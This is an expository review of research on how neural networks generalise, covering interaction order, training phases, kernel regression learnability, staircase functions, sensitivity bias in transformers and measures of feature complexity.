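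The experiment shows that memorising exceptions takes high-order interactions, but not that the high-order interactions of a network trained on correct labels are also memorised exceptions. He and colleagues, who share a senior author with Zhou and colleagues, made a related criticism in 2025. They wrote that the two experiments supporting the claim about high-order interactions, one with label noise and one with input noise, lacked sufficient rigour. They thought each individual interaction needed to be tested, which their second network was meant to do. Their criticism is a little unfair to Zhou and colleagues, who did address generalisation directly by comparing training and test examples, though only for each order as a whole.

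### Two phases of training

The order of a network's interactions changes during training. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues tracked this change in image classifiers, two BERT language models and a classifier of three-dimensional objects, training each for 512 epochs. Before training, when the weights are random, most of the interaction strength is at middle orders. In the first phase, middle- and high-order interactions weaken and low-order ones strengthen, until the networks use almost only the lowest orders. In the second phase, the networks add interactions of gradually increasing order. Quanshi Zhang and colleagues observed the same sequence in a VGG-16 in 2026.

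Junpeng Zhang and colleagues set the start of the second phase at the epoch when the gap between training and test loss began to widen. (Loss, which training reduces, measures how little probability the network gives to the correct labels.) Their report that the second phase and the widening begin together is therefore true by definition. The informative finding is that most of the networks had only interactions of the lowest orders just before that epoch.

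Even if the timing is right, other things change at the same time. The network's outputs grow enormously during training, which is why Quanshi Zhang and colleagues divide all interaction strengths by an overall average. An explanation of the widening gap based on this growth would fit the same timing.

A network can also keep improving while the gap widens. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues point out that test accuracy continues to rise in the second phase, because the network learns generalisable and non-generalisable interactions together. Stopping training at the end of the first phase would keep the gap small, but the network would classify new images less accurately than if training had continued.

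He and colleagues divide training into three phases, based on the overall transfer rate of salient interactions. Before training, most interactions do not transfer. In the first phase, the transfer rate rises as the network loses its random interactions and learns simple ones. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of all orders, but the new ones transfer less and less, and the test loss falls more slowly than the training loss. In the third phase, the network has finished learning low-order interactions and adds only high-order ones, which often do not transfer. The training loss continues to fall while the test loss stays level or rises.

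A network's transfer rate can fall while the network is still improving. Suppose a network has a total interaction strength of 8, of which 6 transfers, and after more training it has a total of 15, of which 9 transfers. Its transfer rate has fallen from 75% to 60%, but its transferable strength has grown by half. The second phase can therefore increase the gap and still be useful. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved why the three phases occur.

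### The noise model

Ren, Zhang and colleagues present a mathematical explanation of the two phases in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024). They consider one input and all its masked versions. By universal matching, the score of a masked version is the sum of the contributions of all sets whose parts are still visible. They write the contribution of a set *T* as a weight *w_T* multiplied by a trigger, which is 1 if all parts of *T* are visible and 0 otherwise.

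In this model, the target of training is the set of weights *w** that the network has when training ends. The researchers measure *w** in the finished network and ask which weights the network should have had earlier in training. If nothing interfered, minimising the average squared difference from the final scores would give *w** immediately.

The interference comes from noise. At the start, a network's parameters are random, and the researchers treat training as a gradual removal of this randomness. They assume that it disturbs every trigger independently, with a variance of 2^|*T*| *σ*², where *σ*² is the noise level. The variance doubles with each added part, as it does when the scores contain random errors. Averaged over the noise, the quantity to minimise becomes

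average squared error + *σ*² Σ 2^|*T*| *w_T*².

The second term penalises large weights, and for a given weight the penalty is 512 times as large at order 10 as at order 1. Ren and colleagues derive the exact weights that minimise the whole expression for any noise level.

To see how the solution behaves, suppose the final network has a single interaction, of order *k*, and the model may use only that interaction. All *k* parts are visible in 1/2^*k* of the masked versions, so each added part halves the benefit of having the interaction and doubles the penalty. The best weight is the final weight divided by 1 + 4^*k* *σ*². The table gives the best weight as a percentage of the final weight.

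| Order | *σ*² = 0.01 | *σ*² = 0.0001 | *σ*² = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 61 | 99 | 100 |
| 5 | 9 | 91 | 100 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 13 | 94 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 49 |

As the noise falls, the interactions appear in order of size, as in the second phase. In the full model, smaller sets can partly replace a larger one that the penalty suppresses. For example, if the score is 1 when two parts are both visible and 0 otherwise, the best fit without a term for the pair is −1/4 plus 1/2 for each visible part. This matches the experiment described above, in which Zhou and colleagues' five-layer network approached a high-order AND through lower-order interactions.

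Ren and colleagues prove that the weights equal *w** when the noise is zero. They also claim that lower noise always shifts the balance towards higher orders, and support this with numerical curves for several numbers of input parts. Their explanation of the first phase is less detailed. They say that the best weights for a high noise level replace the random initial interactions, but they don't derive a curve for this transition.

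The model matched the measured distributions of interaction strength across orders in image classifiers, BERT models and a classifier of three-dimensional objects. The researchers took the final interactions from the trained network and fitted one number at each epoch, the noise level, to give the best match. The model therefore does not predict when high orders appear or how strong they will finally be.

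The suppression of high orders also depends on how the noise enters the model. Ren and colleagues first derive the noise as an error in a set's contribution, with a variance of 2^|*T*| *σ*² whatever the contribution's size. Dividing by the weight turns this into noise in the trigger, so a set with a small weight should have a noisier trigger. Assumption 1 in the paper instead gives all sets of the same order equally noisy triggers. Without this simplification, the penalty would be the same for every choice of weights, and minimising the expression would not suppress any order.

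Even if the model is correct, it describes only the sequence in which a network learns its interactions, not how well they apply to new data. If the correct rule has order 10, as for the form with ten boxes, the network learns it last under the model, but the rule still generalises. The link between the second phase and overfitting therefore depends on the measured transfer rates.

### Declining curves and spindles

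The random interactions of an untrained network form what the group calls a spindle, with most of the strength at the middle orders and little at the lowest and highest. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues explain that if every set has a random contribution of the same typical size, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of sets at that order, which for ten parts is highest at order 5. Ren and colleagues assume instead that the random errors are in the scores, which makes the typical contribution grow with order. This moves the peak from order 5 to order 6, but the shape remains a spindle.

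Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, extend this description to trained networks. They claim that generalisable interactions weaken as order increases, while the strength of non-generalisable interactions follows a spindle-shaped curve, greatest at the middle orders. Combining the two curves would give a transfer rate that is high at order 1 and falls towards the middle orders, as in the 2026 measurements.

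The group interprets this result to mean that a network overfits by learning complex patterns, which fail on new data because they are complex. But if the interactions that do not transfer were random and equally likely for every set, they would also form a spindle, because most sets are of middle size. The transfer rate would then fall with order even if no interaction failed because of its complexity. To tell these interpretations apart, one would have to compare interactions of different orders that are equally strong and equally well measured.

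### The middle-order bottleneck

Deng and colleagues call the weak pair effects at middle context orders a bottleneck. As explained above, this does not conflict with the many salient interactions that Zhou and colleagues counted at middle orders, because order and context order are different quantities.

An interaction of middle order has little influence at middle context orders. For example, if there are ten parts, an interaction of order 5 that contains the pair being studied also contains three other parts, and it affects the pair only if all three are visible. This is true of 7% of the possible contexts when four of the eight other parts are visible, 36% when six are, and 100% when all eight are. Interactions of order 5 therefore show up mainly at high context orders. Deng and colleagues also average over all contexts of the same size. There are 70 contexts with four visible parts but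 only one with eight, so positive and negative effects have more chance to cancel at middle orders.

The count by Zhou and colleagues does not show that networks prefer middle orders either, because there are more possible sets at those orders. If 25 of the 252 sets of order 5 and 5 of the 10 sets of order 1 were salient, order 5 would have five times as many salient interactions, even though any given set of order 1 would be about five times as likely to be salient.

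## Polynomial degree and frequency

Both theory and measurements link polynomial degree to generalisation, whereas the evidence for interaction order comes mainly from measurements. For a simplified model of a very wide network, researchers can calculate how many examples it needs to learn a pattern of a given degree and what test error to expect. Real networks sometimes need far fewer examples, for reasons that are partly understood.

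### Degree and frequency

Any function of *d* variables, each either +1 or −1, is a weighted sum of products of the variables, with one product for each subset. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, call this sum the Fourier-Walsh expansion. The weight of a product is the average, over all inputs, of the function multiplied by that product. The degree of a term is the number of variables in it, and the degree of a function is the highest degree among its terms with non-zero weight.

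For example, a majority vote among three variables returns whichever sign at least two of them share. Its expansion is

maj(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₃ − ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

If all three variables are +1, the sum is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If *x*₃ changes to −1, the sum is still 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. When a function only takes the values +1 and −1, its squared weights add up to 1, so the total of the squared weights at each degree is the share of the function at that degree. Three quarters of the majority vote is at degree 1 and one quarter is at degree 3. The parity function, which is the product of all *d* variables, is entirely at degree *d*.

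Degree is similar to interaction order but is not the same quantity. Interaction order is based on masking, which corresponds to the values 1 and 0, and the same function has different terms in that expansion than in the one used for degree.

For continuous inputs, waves take the place of products, and frequency takes the place of degree. A high-frequency wave changes a lot between neighbouring points. Similarly, high-degree products vary more between neighbouring inputs, because changing the sign of one randomly chosen variable out of *d* changes the sign of a product of *k* variables with probability *k*/*d*.

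Neural networks tend to fit low frequencies first, which researchers call spectral bias. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) lists Rahaman and colleagues (2019) and Xu and colleagues (2019) among the studies that traced this bias over the course of training. Other studies examined how the bias varies with the number of training examples. Both kinds of spectral bias appear in kernel regression, where researchers can calculate them.

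### Kernel regression as a model of a wide network

Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input, as measured by a function *K*(*x*, *x*′) called the kernel. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, with weights chosen so that the predictions on the training inputs match their labels. An optional setting called the ridge, *δ*, penalises complicated fits and allows some mismatch.

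Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, explain that training a network with infinitely wide layers gives the same result as kernel regression without a ridge, if the random starting weights have a suitable scale. When all layers are trained, the corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which treats two inputs as similar if small changes to the weights tend to move their outputs together. In this limit the weights hardly move from their starting values, so the features are those of the random initial network and training only determines how much each one counts.

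A kernel can be split into components, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that says how much it contributes to the similarity:

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ *λ_i* *φ_i*(*x*) *φ_i*(*x*′).

Simon and colleagues point out that, for a fully connected network with inputs of +1 and −1, the eigenfunctions are exactly the products in the Fourier-Walsh expansion. Each eigenvalue depends only on the product's degree. It never increases from one odd degree to the next or from one even degree to the next, but this result doesn't cover comparisons between odd and even degrees.

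Simon and colleagues call the share of a component that kernel regression recovers, on average over training sets, its learnability. If the target function contains *φ_i* with weight *v_i*, the average prediction contains it with weight *L_i* *v_i*, where

*L_i* = *λ_i* / (*λ_i* + *κ*).

The number *κ* is the same for all components. It is the positive solution of

*n* = Σ *λ_i* / (*λ_i* + *κ*) + *δ*/*κ*,

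where *n* is the number of training examples. More examples make *κ* smaller. The method recovers components whose eigenvalues are well above *κ* almost completely and misses those whose eigenvalues are far below it. Without a ridge, the learnabilities add up to exactly *n*. Each training example therefore supplies one unit of learnability, and all the components compete for it.

The expected squared error on new examples is

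*E* = *n* / (*n* − Σ *L_i*²) × (Σ (1 − *L_i*)² *v_i*² + *σ*²),

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The bracket contains the part of the target that the method misses, plus the noise. The factor in front is greater than 1 because the method also fits the noise and the missed components in the training data, which distorts its predictions elsewhere. Canatar and colleagues had derived an equivalent formula with methods from statistical physics. (Their *κ* is *n* times as large, and they leave out the noise in the test labels.)

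The rule that the learnabilities add up to *n* is a theorem, but the formulas for individual components and for the test error rely on an approximation that treats the features as independent Gaussian variables. Simon and colleagues checked the approximation on networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. The predictions closely matched the results for binary inputs, for points on circles and spheres, and for two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment they varied the width and found good agreement even at 20 units.

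### Why high degrees need more data

With 20 binary inputs, there are 20 terms of degree 1, 190 of degree 2, 1,140 of degree 3 and 4,845 of degree 4. The kernel of a fully connected network has the same eigenvalue for all terms of the same degree, so *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is no easier to learn than any of the other 1,139 products of three variables. Learning one of them well takes about as many examples as learning all of them.

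Suppose, for example, that the eigenvalue is 1 at degree 0 and is divided by 20 with each further degree. Solving the equation for *κ* without a ridge gives the learnabilities in the table. The last column gives the expected test error for the target function *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with noise-free labels.

| Examples | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Test error for *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
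| 100 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.0001 |

With 100 examples, kernel regression does worse than always predicting 0, which would give an error of 1. It fits the labels with terms of degree 1 and 2 that happen to agree with *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ on those 100 inputs but not on others. Simon and colleagues show that this happens for every component with a sufficiently small eigenvalue.

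Parity is the extreme case. For an odd number of inputs *d*, Simon and colleagues prove that the error is at least (1 − *n*/2^(*d*−1))² for any number of examples *n* up to 2^(*d*−1). With 21 inputs, reducing the error to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible examples.

In this model, low-degree terms carry over to new data better than high-degree ones. The claim is harder to apply to photographs, because the eigenfunctions are no longer products of a few input variables. Researchers have to compute them numerically from the data, and "simple" then means only that a component has a large eigenvalue.

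Canatar and colleagues compared two tasks with handwritten digits from MNIST: telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar, but the leading eigenfunctions accounted for more of the labels in the first task. The test error fell faster in that task, as the formula predicted. They call this match between the target and the leading eigenfunctions task-model alignment. Calculating it requires the labels, so it explains why a task is easy for a given kernel but cannot be used to identify easy tasks from the images alone.

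The same theory explains why reusing images hardly raised the test error in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiment. Stopping training early has nearly the same effect as adding a ridge penalty. Early in training, *κ* therefore depends on training time and hardly at all on the number of examples, so extra images make little difference. Later, *κ* reaches a minimum determined by the number of examples, and only more data can reduce it further. Simon and colleagues reproduced this pattern with kernel regression on MNIST.

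### Staircase functions

Kernel regression needs so many examples because its features are fixed. Abbe and colleagues call any method that only fits weights to fixed features a linear method. If the target has degree *D* and depends on a few of the *d* inputs, which could be any of them, the number of examples or features a linear method needs grows at least as fast as *d*^*D*. Networks of ordinary width can do better because training also changes their features.

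How much better they do depends on the function. Abbe and colleagues compare

*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

Both functions have degree 3 and use the same three variables. Linear methods need on the order of *d*³ examples to learn either one. A two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can learn the second function, called a staircase, from a number of examples proportional to *d*. In the same setting, that many examples are not enough for it to learn the first function.

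The difference arises at the start of training, when each unit in the first layer gives every input a random weight of about 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. A unit's response contains the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with a coefficient of roughly *w*₁*w*₂*w*₃, where *w*₁ is the unit's weight for *x*₁, and so on. Increasing *w*₁ therefore improves the fit to *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ at a rate of about *w*₂*w*₃, or 1/*d*. With 100 inputs this rate is 0.01, a signal so weak that random variation between examples easily hides it.

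The staircase also contains the term *x*₁, which produces a strong signal for *w*₁ however many inputs there are. Once *w*₁ has grown, *x*₁*x*₂ produces a signal for *w*₂ about as large as *w*₁. After *w*₂ has grown too, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ does the same for *w*₃. The network finds the variables one at a time, whereas to learn *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ alone it would have to find all three together.

Abbe and colleagues generalise this to the merged-staircase property. A function has it if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. The function *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃ has the property, but *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ does not, because its last term adds two variables at once. For two-layer networks in a certain limit of large width, they prove that a function must have this property to be learnable from a number of examples proportional to *d*. The property is also nearly sufficient.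 Some functions with symmetric terms are exceptions, but they require such exact relations between the weights that randomly chosen weights would avoid them.

### Leap complexity

In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz extend the idea to functions without the merged-staircase property. The leap of a function is the smallest *k* for which its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most *k* new variables. The staircase has leap 1, *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ has leap 2, and *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ has leap 3.

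They conjecture that SGD needs about *d*^(*k*−1) steps to learn a function of leap *k*, or about *d* steps if the leap is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their setting every step uses a new example, so this is also the number of examples needed. The table applies their results to three functions of degree 6.

| Target function | Leap | Examples for kernel methods | Examples for a network trained with SGD |
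|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 6 | at least *d*⁶ | *d*⁵ |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 3 | at least *d*⁶ | *d*² |
| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + … + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 1 | at least *d*⁶ | *d* |

With 100 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, the three networks need 10 billion, 10,000 and 100 examples, compared with a trillion for kernel methods. The targets have the same degree in all three cases, but they differ in whether they also contain lower-degree terms that lead to the highest one. Without such terms, even a network that learns features reduces the number of examples needed by only a factor of *d* compared with kernel methods.

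The researchers illustrated this with a network of 300 units and *d* = 100 inputs. The target function had four terms: *x*₁ and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 variables. The test error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network learned another term. The first term took roughly *d* steps, the next two about *d*³ each, and the last about *d*⁴, in line with the 4, 4 and 5 new variables that the last three terms introduce. The function has degree 14, so a kernel method would need on the order of 10²⁸ examples.

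The conjecture has been proved only for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and target functions of a particular form, such as nested products. The proofs also use a modified form of SGD that trains one layer after the other and limits the size of the weights. For binary inputs and ordinary SGD, the support comes from experiments and from a lower bound of about *d*^*k* on the computation time of algorithms that access the data only through noisy averages. The researchers expect that reusing examples would reduce the number needed to about *d*^(*k*/2), but they have not proved this.

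Degree can still matter once a network has found the right variables. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a weighted sum of all the relevant variables plus a product of many of them. The leap is 1, because the single-variable terms reveal every relevant variable. The network must still represent the product, which may be difficult if its degree is high. The theory avoids this problem by keeping the number of relevant variables fixed while the total number of inputs grows.

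A later paper, *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026), uses a related idea to study deep networks, hierarchical staircase functions. It shows that this class includes functions with a bounded leap if each new term may draw on only a fixed number of earlier terms.

The staircase results qualify the view based on interaction order. A network can learn a term with many variables from few examples, and generalise to new inputs, if simpler terms lead to it. So to know whether a complex pattern in real data will generalise, we would have to know which simpler patterns accompany it.

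### Learned features on real images

*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with kernel regression using the same networks' tangent kernels. On targets with the merged-staircase property, the networks' test error was orders of magnitude lower with more than about 1,000 training examples. But on CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, was no better than its kernel until there were about 10,000 examples. Fixed features like the kernel's thus explain much of how well a network classifies photographs when data are scarce. The comparison does not show whether the ResNet's advantage with more data comes from anything like a staircase.

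Göring and colleagues also tested whether networks that change their features more generalise better. They measured how much the tangent kernel changed during training on true and shuffled labels. On CIFAR-10, the measure did not distinguish between the two, although a network can learn nothing useful from shuffled labels. On the staircase targets it did at first, but rescaling the network's output removed the difference and hardly affected the generalisation error. A large change in the features therefore does not show that the new features are useful.

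### Sensitivity in transformers

Transformers are the networks behind today's language models. They process a sequence of symbols, and each position collects information from the others through a weighted average, a step called attention. Most work on this kind of simplicity in transformers measures sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of variables that would each change the output if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs.

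For the majority vote among three variables, flipping one variable never changes the result at the two inputs where all three agree. At each of the other six inputs, two of the three possible flips change it. The average sensitivity is therefore 12/8 = 1.5. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use the known identity that a function's average sensitivity equals the sum, over all terms in its Fourier-Walsh expansion, of the term's degree multiplied by its squared weight. For the majority vote, this sum is 1 × ¾ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5. A function with low average sensitivity must therefore have most of its squared weight on low-degree terms.

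With *N* inputs, parity has an average sensitivity of *N*, a majority vote has one that grows like √*N*, and a function that returns its first input has one of 1. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra and colleagues describe sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. Hahn and Rofin report that the paper's experiments showed transformers are biased towards functions of low sensitivity.

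Hahn and Rofin attribute this preference to the way attention averages over all positions. Changing one symbol among *N* typically changes the result by only about 1/*N*. For parity, each such change must reverse the output, so the network has to amplify tiny differences. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a set of activations by their spread, which makes small differences large when the spread is close to zero. But this works only if the weights are tuned very precisely.

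Their main theorem makes this exact for transformers with outputs of +1 and −1. If the weights change by a small random amount, then for long enough inputs the average squared change in the output is at least about the average sensitivity divided by *N*, however small the change to the weights, with a correction that becomes negligible in wide networks. For parity the ratio is 1, so even the slightest change to the weights ruins the predictions on long inputs. For a majority vote the ratio approaches zero, so the theorem guarantees no minimum change in the output. Some transformers do compute parity, but they are isolated points among all possible settings of the weights, and training rarely finds them.

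To see how this affects generalisation, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of ten binary inputs, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. When each transformer then labelled all 1,024, the resulting functions had a lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the difference was largest for the smallest training sets. New transformers trained on these functions were also less fragile when their weights changed. Because the true functions were random, no method could have predicted the missing labels. The experiment therefore shows how transformers label unseen inputs, but it can't show whether this tendency is useful.

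Hahn and Rofin write that a bias towards low sensitivity does not necessarily help in practice, and that their theory predicts good generalisation only to the extent that real data have limited sensitivity. There is some evidence beyond binary functions. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues found that lower sensitivity goes with greater robustness and less fragile solutions.

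Intermediate steps help transformers much as they help SGD learn a staircase. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write the parity of the first symbol, then of the first two, and so on, instead of computing the parity of the whole sequence in one step. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and one more symbol, so the sensitivity of each step stays low. The solutions were far less fragile than those for single-step parity, even for sequences of about 300 symbols.

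Transformers also learn in stages without such help. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes small language models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. The models first predicted the last symbol from the few symbols just before it and later learned the rules of the grammar, and the test loss dropped separately at each stage. The paper's explanation is that training picks up the strongest correlations first, which aren't necessarily the ones involving the fewest symbols.

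In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), sequence length had little effect on when in training transformers learned to combine single steps into sequences. Longer sequences did delay learning when the transformers had to infer a single step from whole sequences.

### Where average sensitivity fails

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, found that a function's average sensitivity is not enough to tell whether a random transformer is likely to compute it. They prove that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs of sensitivity zero, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so a random transformer almost surely does not compute it. The same is true of the function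 that returns its first bit, even though its average sensitivity is low, because flipping that bit always changes the output.

This result is awkward for any ranking by degree. The theorem excludes the function that returns the first input, which is very simple and has degree 1. It does not exclude a majority vote among an odd number of variables, which has the highest possible degree, because there are a huge number of inputs at which no single flip changes the output. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn the majority function reliably at moderate lengths, and they conjecture that it occupies a region of non-zero volume among the possible weights.

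Transformers nevertheless learn to return the first input at moderate lengths too. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns very long inputs. It guarantees at least *N*^((*D*−1)/(2*L*) − 5) inputs of sensitivity zero, where *N* is the input length, *D* the number of activations at each position and *L* the number of layers. With *D* = 4,096 and *L* = 32, the exponent is about 59. For inputs of 500 symbols, *N*⁵⁹ is more than the number of possible binary inputs, so the guarantee cannot apply at that length. The theorem also describes random rather than trained networks, although in experiments the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

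Low sensitivity helps when inputs contain errors. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, note that if each variable flips with probability *p*, the probability that a function's output changes is at most *p* times its average sensitivity. At an error rate of 1%, this limit is 1.5% for a majority vote among three variables. For parity with 20 inputs, the limit is 20% and the actual probability is about 17%.

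The same preference can do harm when the errors are in the training data. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on inputs with randomly flipped variables but correct labels, and tested them on clean inputs. The transformers often succeeded when the target was a majority vote among an odd number of variables. They learned the parity of a few variables more often than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. But they usually failed when the target was a random function of a few variables, even though their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible.

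The failure occurs because the best rule for noisy inputs can be simpler than the true one. Suppose the label is 1 only if three variables are all 1, and noise flips each variable with probability 25%. When all three appear as 1, the chance that they were all 1 before the noise is 0.75³, or 42%, so the best guess is still 0. The best rule for the noisy data is therefore to answer 0 every time. This rule has a sensitivity of zero and is wrong on one clean input in eight.

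## Features ranked by the computation they need

A pattern can involve many inputs and still be easy to compute. Take an AND of *k* variables that are each 0 or 1. Its order is *k*, but a single unit of a network computes it exactly:

max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x_k* − (*k* − 1)).

A ranking of features by computation can be the reverse of a ranking by order. The AND of *k* variables has order *k*, but the rule is equally simple whether *k* is 3 or 300, because the result is 1 if all the variables are 1 and 0 otherwise. A patch of blue sky covers thousands of pixels, but a network can detect it by adding up their colours. An insect's leg covers far fewer pixels, yet a network has to find edges and join them into a thin bent line to recognise it. In the interaction experiments, a leg that fits inside one image block would count as order 1.

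### Counting nonlinear layers

*Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs* (Jie Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures computation by the number of nonlinear layers. Each layer of a network forms weighted sums and then applies a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. Without the nonlinear steps, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

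The researchers take the activations at one layer of a trained network and reproduce them as closely as possible with one nonlinear layer, then with two, and so on. If Φ_*l*(*x*) is the best reproduction with *l* layers, the component of complexity *l* is

*c_l*(*x*) = Φ_*l*(*x*) − Φ_(*l*−1)(*x*),

the part that *l* layers capture and *l* − 1 layers miss. The definition needs some limit on width, because one nonlinear layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. With unlimited width, practically everything would have complexity 1.

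A component counts as reliable if other networks trained for the same task also learn it. Like the shared interactions of Chen and colleagues, reliable components may not generalise, so the researchers also devised a way to measure how much the components at each level of complexity overfit.

Jie Ren and colleagues report that their analysis also helps improve network performance. This improvement could have other causes, so it is not enough to support the computational view, which is true only if complex components overfit more than simple ones.

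Complexity can rise simply because a task requires it. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) introduces a measure of how nonlinear a network's activations are as a whole. The measure increases during training and is higher for more difficult datasets.

### Reading features out of each layer

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied a single image classifier in more detail, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer, ten for each class. Here a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and its value *z* for an image is how strongly the image activates it. The features outnumber the layer's units by about five to one, because networks appear to represent more patterns than they have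 units. Together the features preserve over 99% of the network's predictions.

The complexity score depends on how early in the network a simple readout can recover *z*. Ordinary information theory is no help here. If someone encrypts a photograph, the result contains exactly as much information as before, but nobody without the key can use it. Fel and colleagues instead use a measure that counts only the information a limited reader can extract, and their reader can only form weighted sums. For each layer *ℓ*, they find the weighted sum of the activations *f_ℓ*(*x*) that best predicts *z*. The usable information *I* is then the *R*² of this prediction multiplied by the variance of *z*. The complexity of the feature is

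*K*(*z*, *x*) = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*f_ℓ*(*x*) → *z*),

where the sum runs over the *n* layers. Suppose a network has four layers and *z* has a variance of 1. A feature with *R*² values of 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1 has a complexity of about 0.08, while one with values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 has a complexity of 0.7. (One sentence in the main text of the paper has the scale the wrong way round, but the appendix has it right.)

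The score overestimates complexity when an early layer contains a feature in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this clearly happens early in training.

To see what the scores mean, they sorted the features into 150 groups and examined 30 of the groups. The simple groups responded to sky, sea, grass, straight lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Many groups of medium complexity were related to people, although ImageNet has no class for people. The most complex groups responded to whiskers and insect legs.

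Complex features tended to become readable later in training, with a moderate correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and lateness. Part of this correlation may come from how the two are scored. Both scores contain the variance of *z*, so a feature that varies little will look both complex and late. The researchers say the variances are typically around 1, but any spread would inflate the correlation.

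Fel and colleagues also measured how much each feature contributes to the class scores. After the first epoch, important features were no simpler than others. By the end of training, the network relied mainly on simple features, and the most important 1% had become simpler on average. They conclude that training moves important features to earlier layers. If so, features become simpler because they are important, not the other way round. However, they extracted the features afresh at each epoch, so simpler features may instead have replaced complex ones among the top 1%.

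Each complex feature contributes little on its own, but removing more and more of them noticeably reduced the network's performance. These are called "support features". The result is evidence against dismissing complex features as memorised accidents. We would need to compare it with the effect of removing equally many simple features to know how much complexity matters here.

Complex features, like high-order interactions, are more sensitive to noise. When Fel and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 2,000 validation images, the values of complex features fluctuated more. This does not show that the features fail on new photographs, just as the noise theorem does not show it for interactions. The experiments do not compare features' behaviour on training and test images, and because they used only one network, they cannot show whether networks with simpler features generalise better.

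### Simple classifiers first

Networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) measures how much of a network's success early in training can be explained by a linear classifier, which compares a single weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold. The explained part is the information that the network's predictions give about the true labels, minus the information they still give once the linear classifier's predictions are known.

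Kalimeris and colleagues trained networks to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first performed as well as a linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information about the labels. An artificial classifier that was equally informative but made its mistakes at random explained only 31%. The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because for this task they chose the one that best matched the network at that point.

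They then compared an 18-layer ResNet with small networks of 2, 4 and 6 layers, using the number of layers as a measure of complexity. Each small network explained most of the ResNet's performance up to some point in training, after which its contribution levelled off. The separation was less clear for 4 and 6 layers, and they note that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity.

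They also report that the network retains the linear classifier, meaning that the amount the classifier explains does not shrink later in training, even once the network fits every training example. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a network that classified every new image correctly would retain every simple classifier by this measure, whatever features it used. Once the network's answers were known, a simple classifier's answers would add no information about the correct ones.

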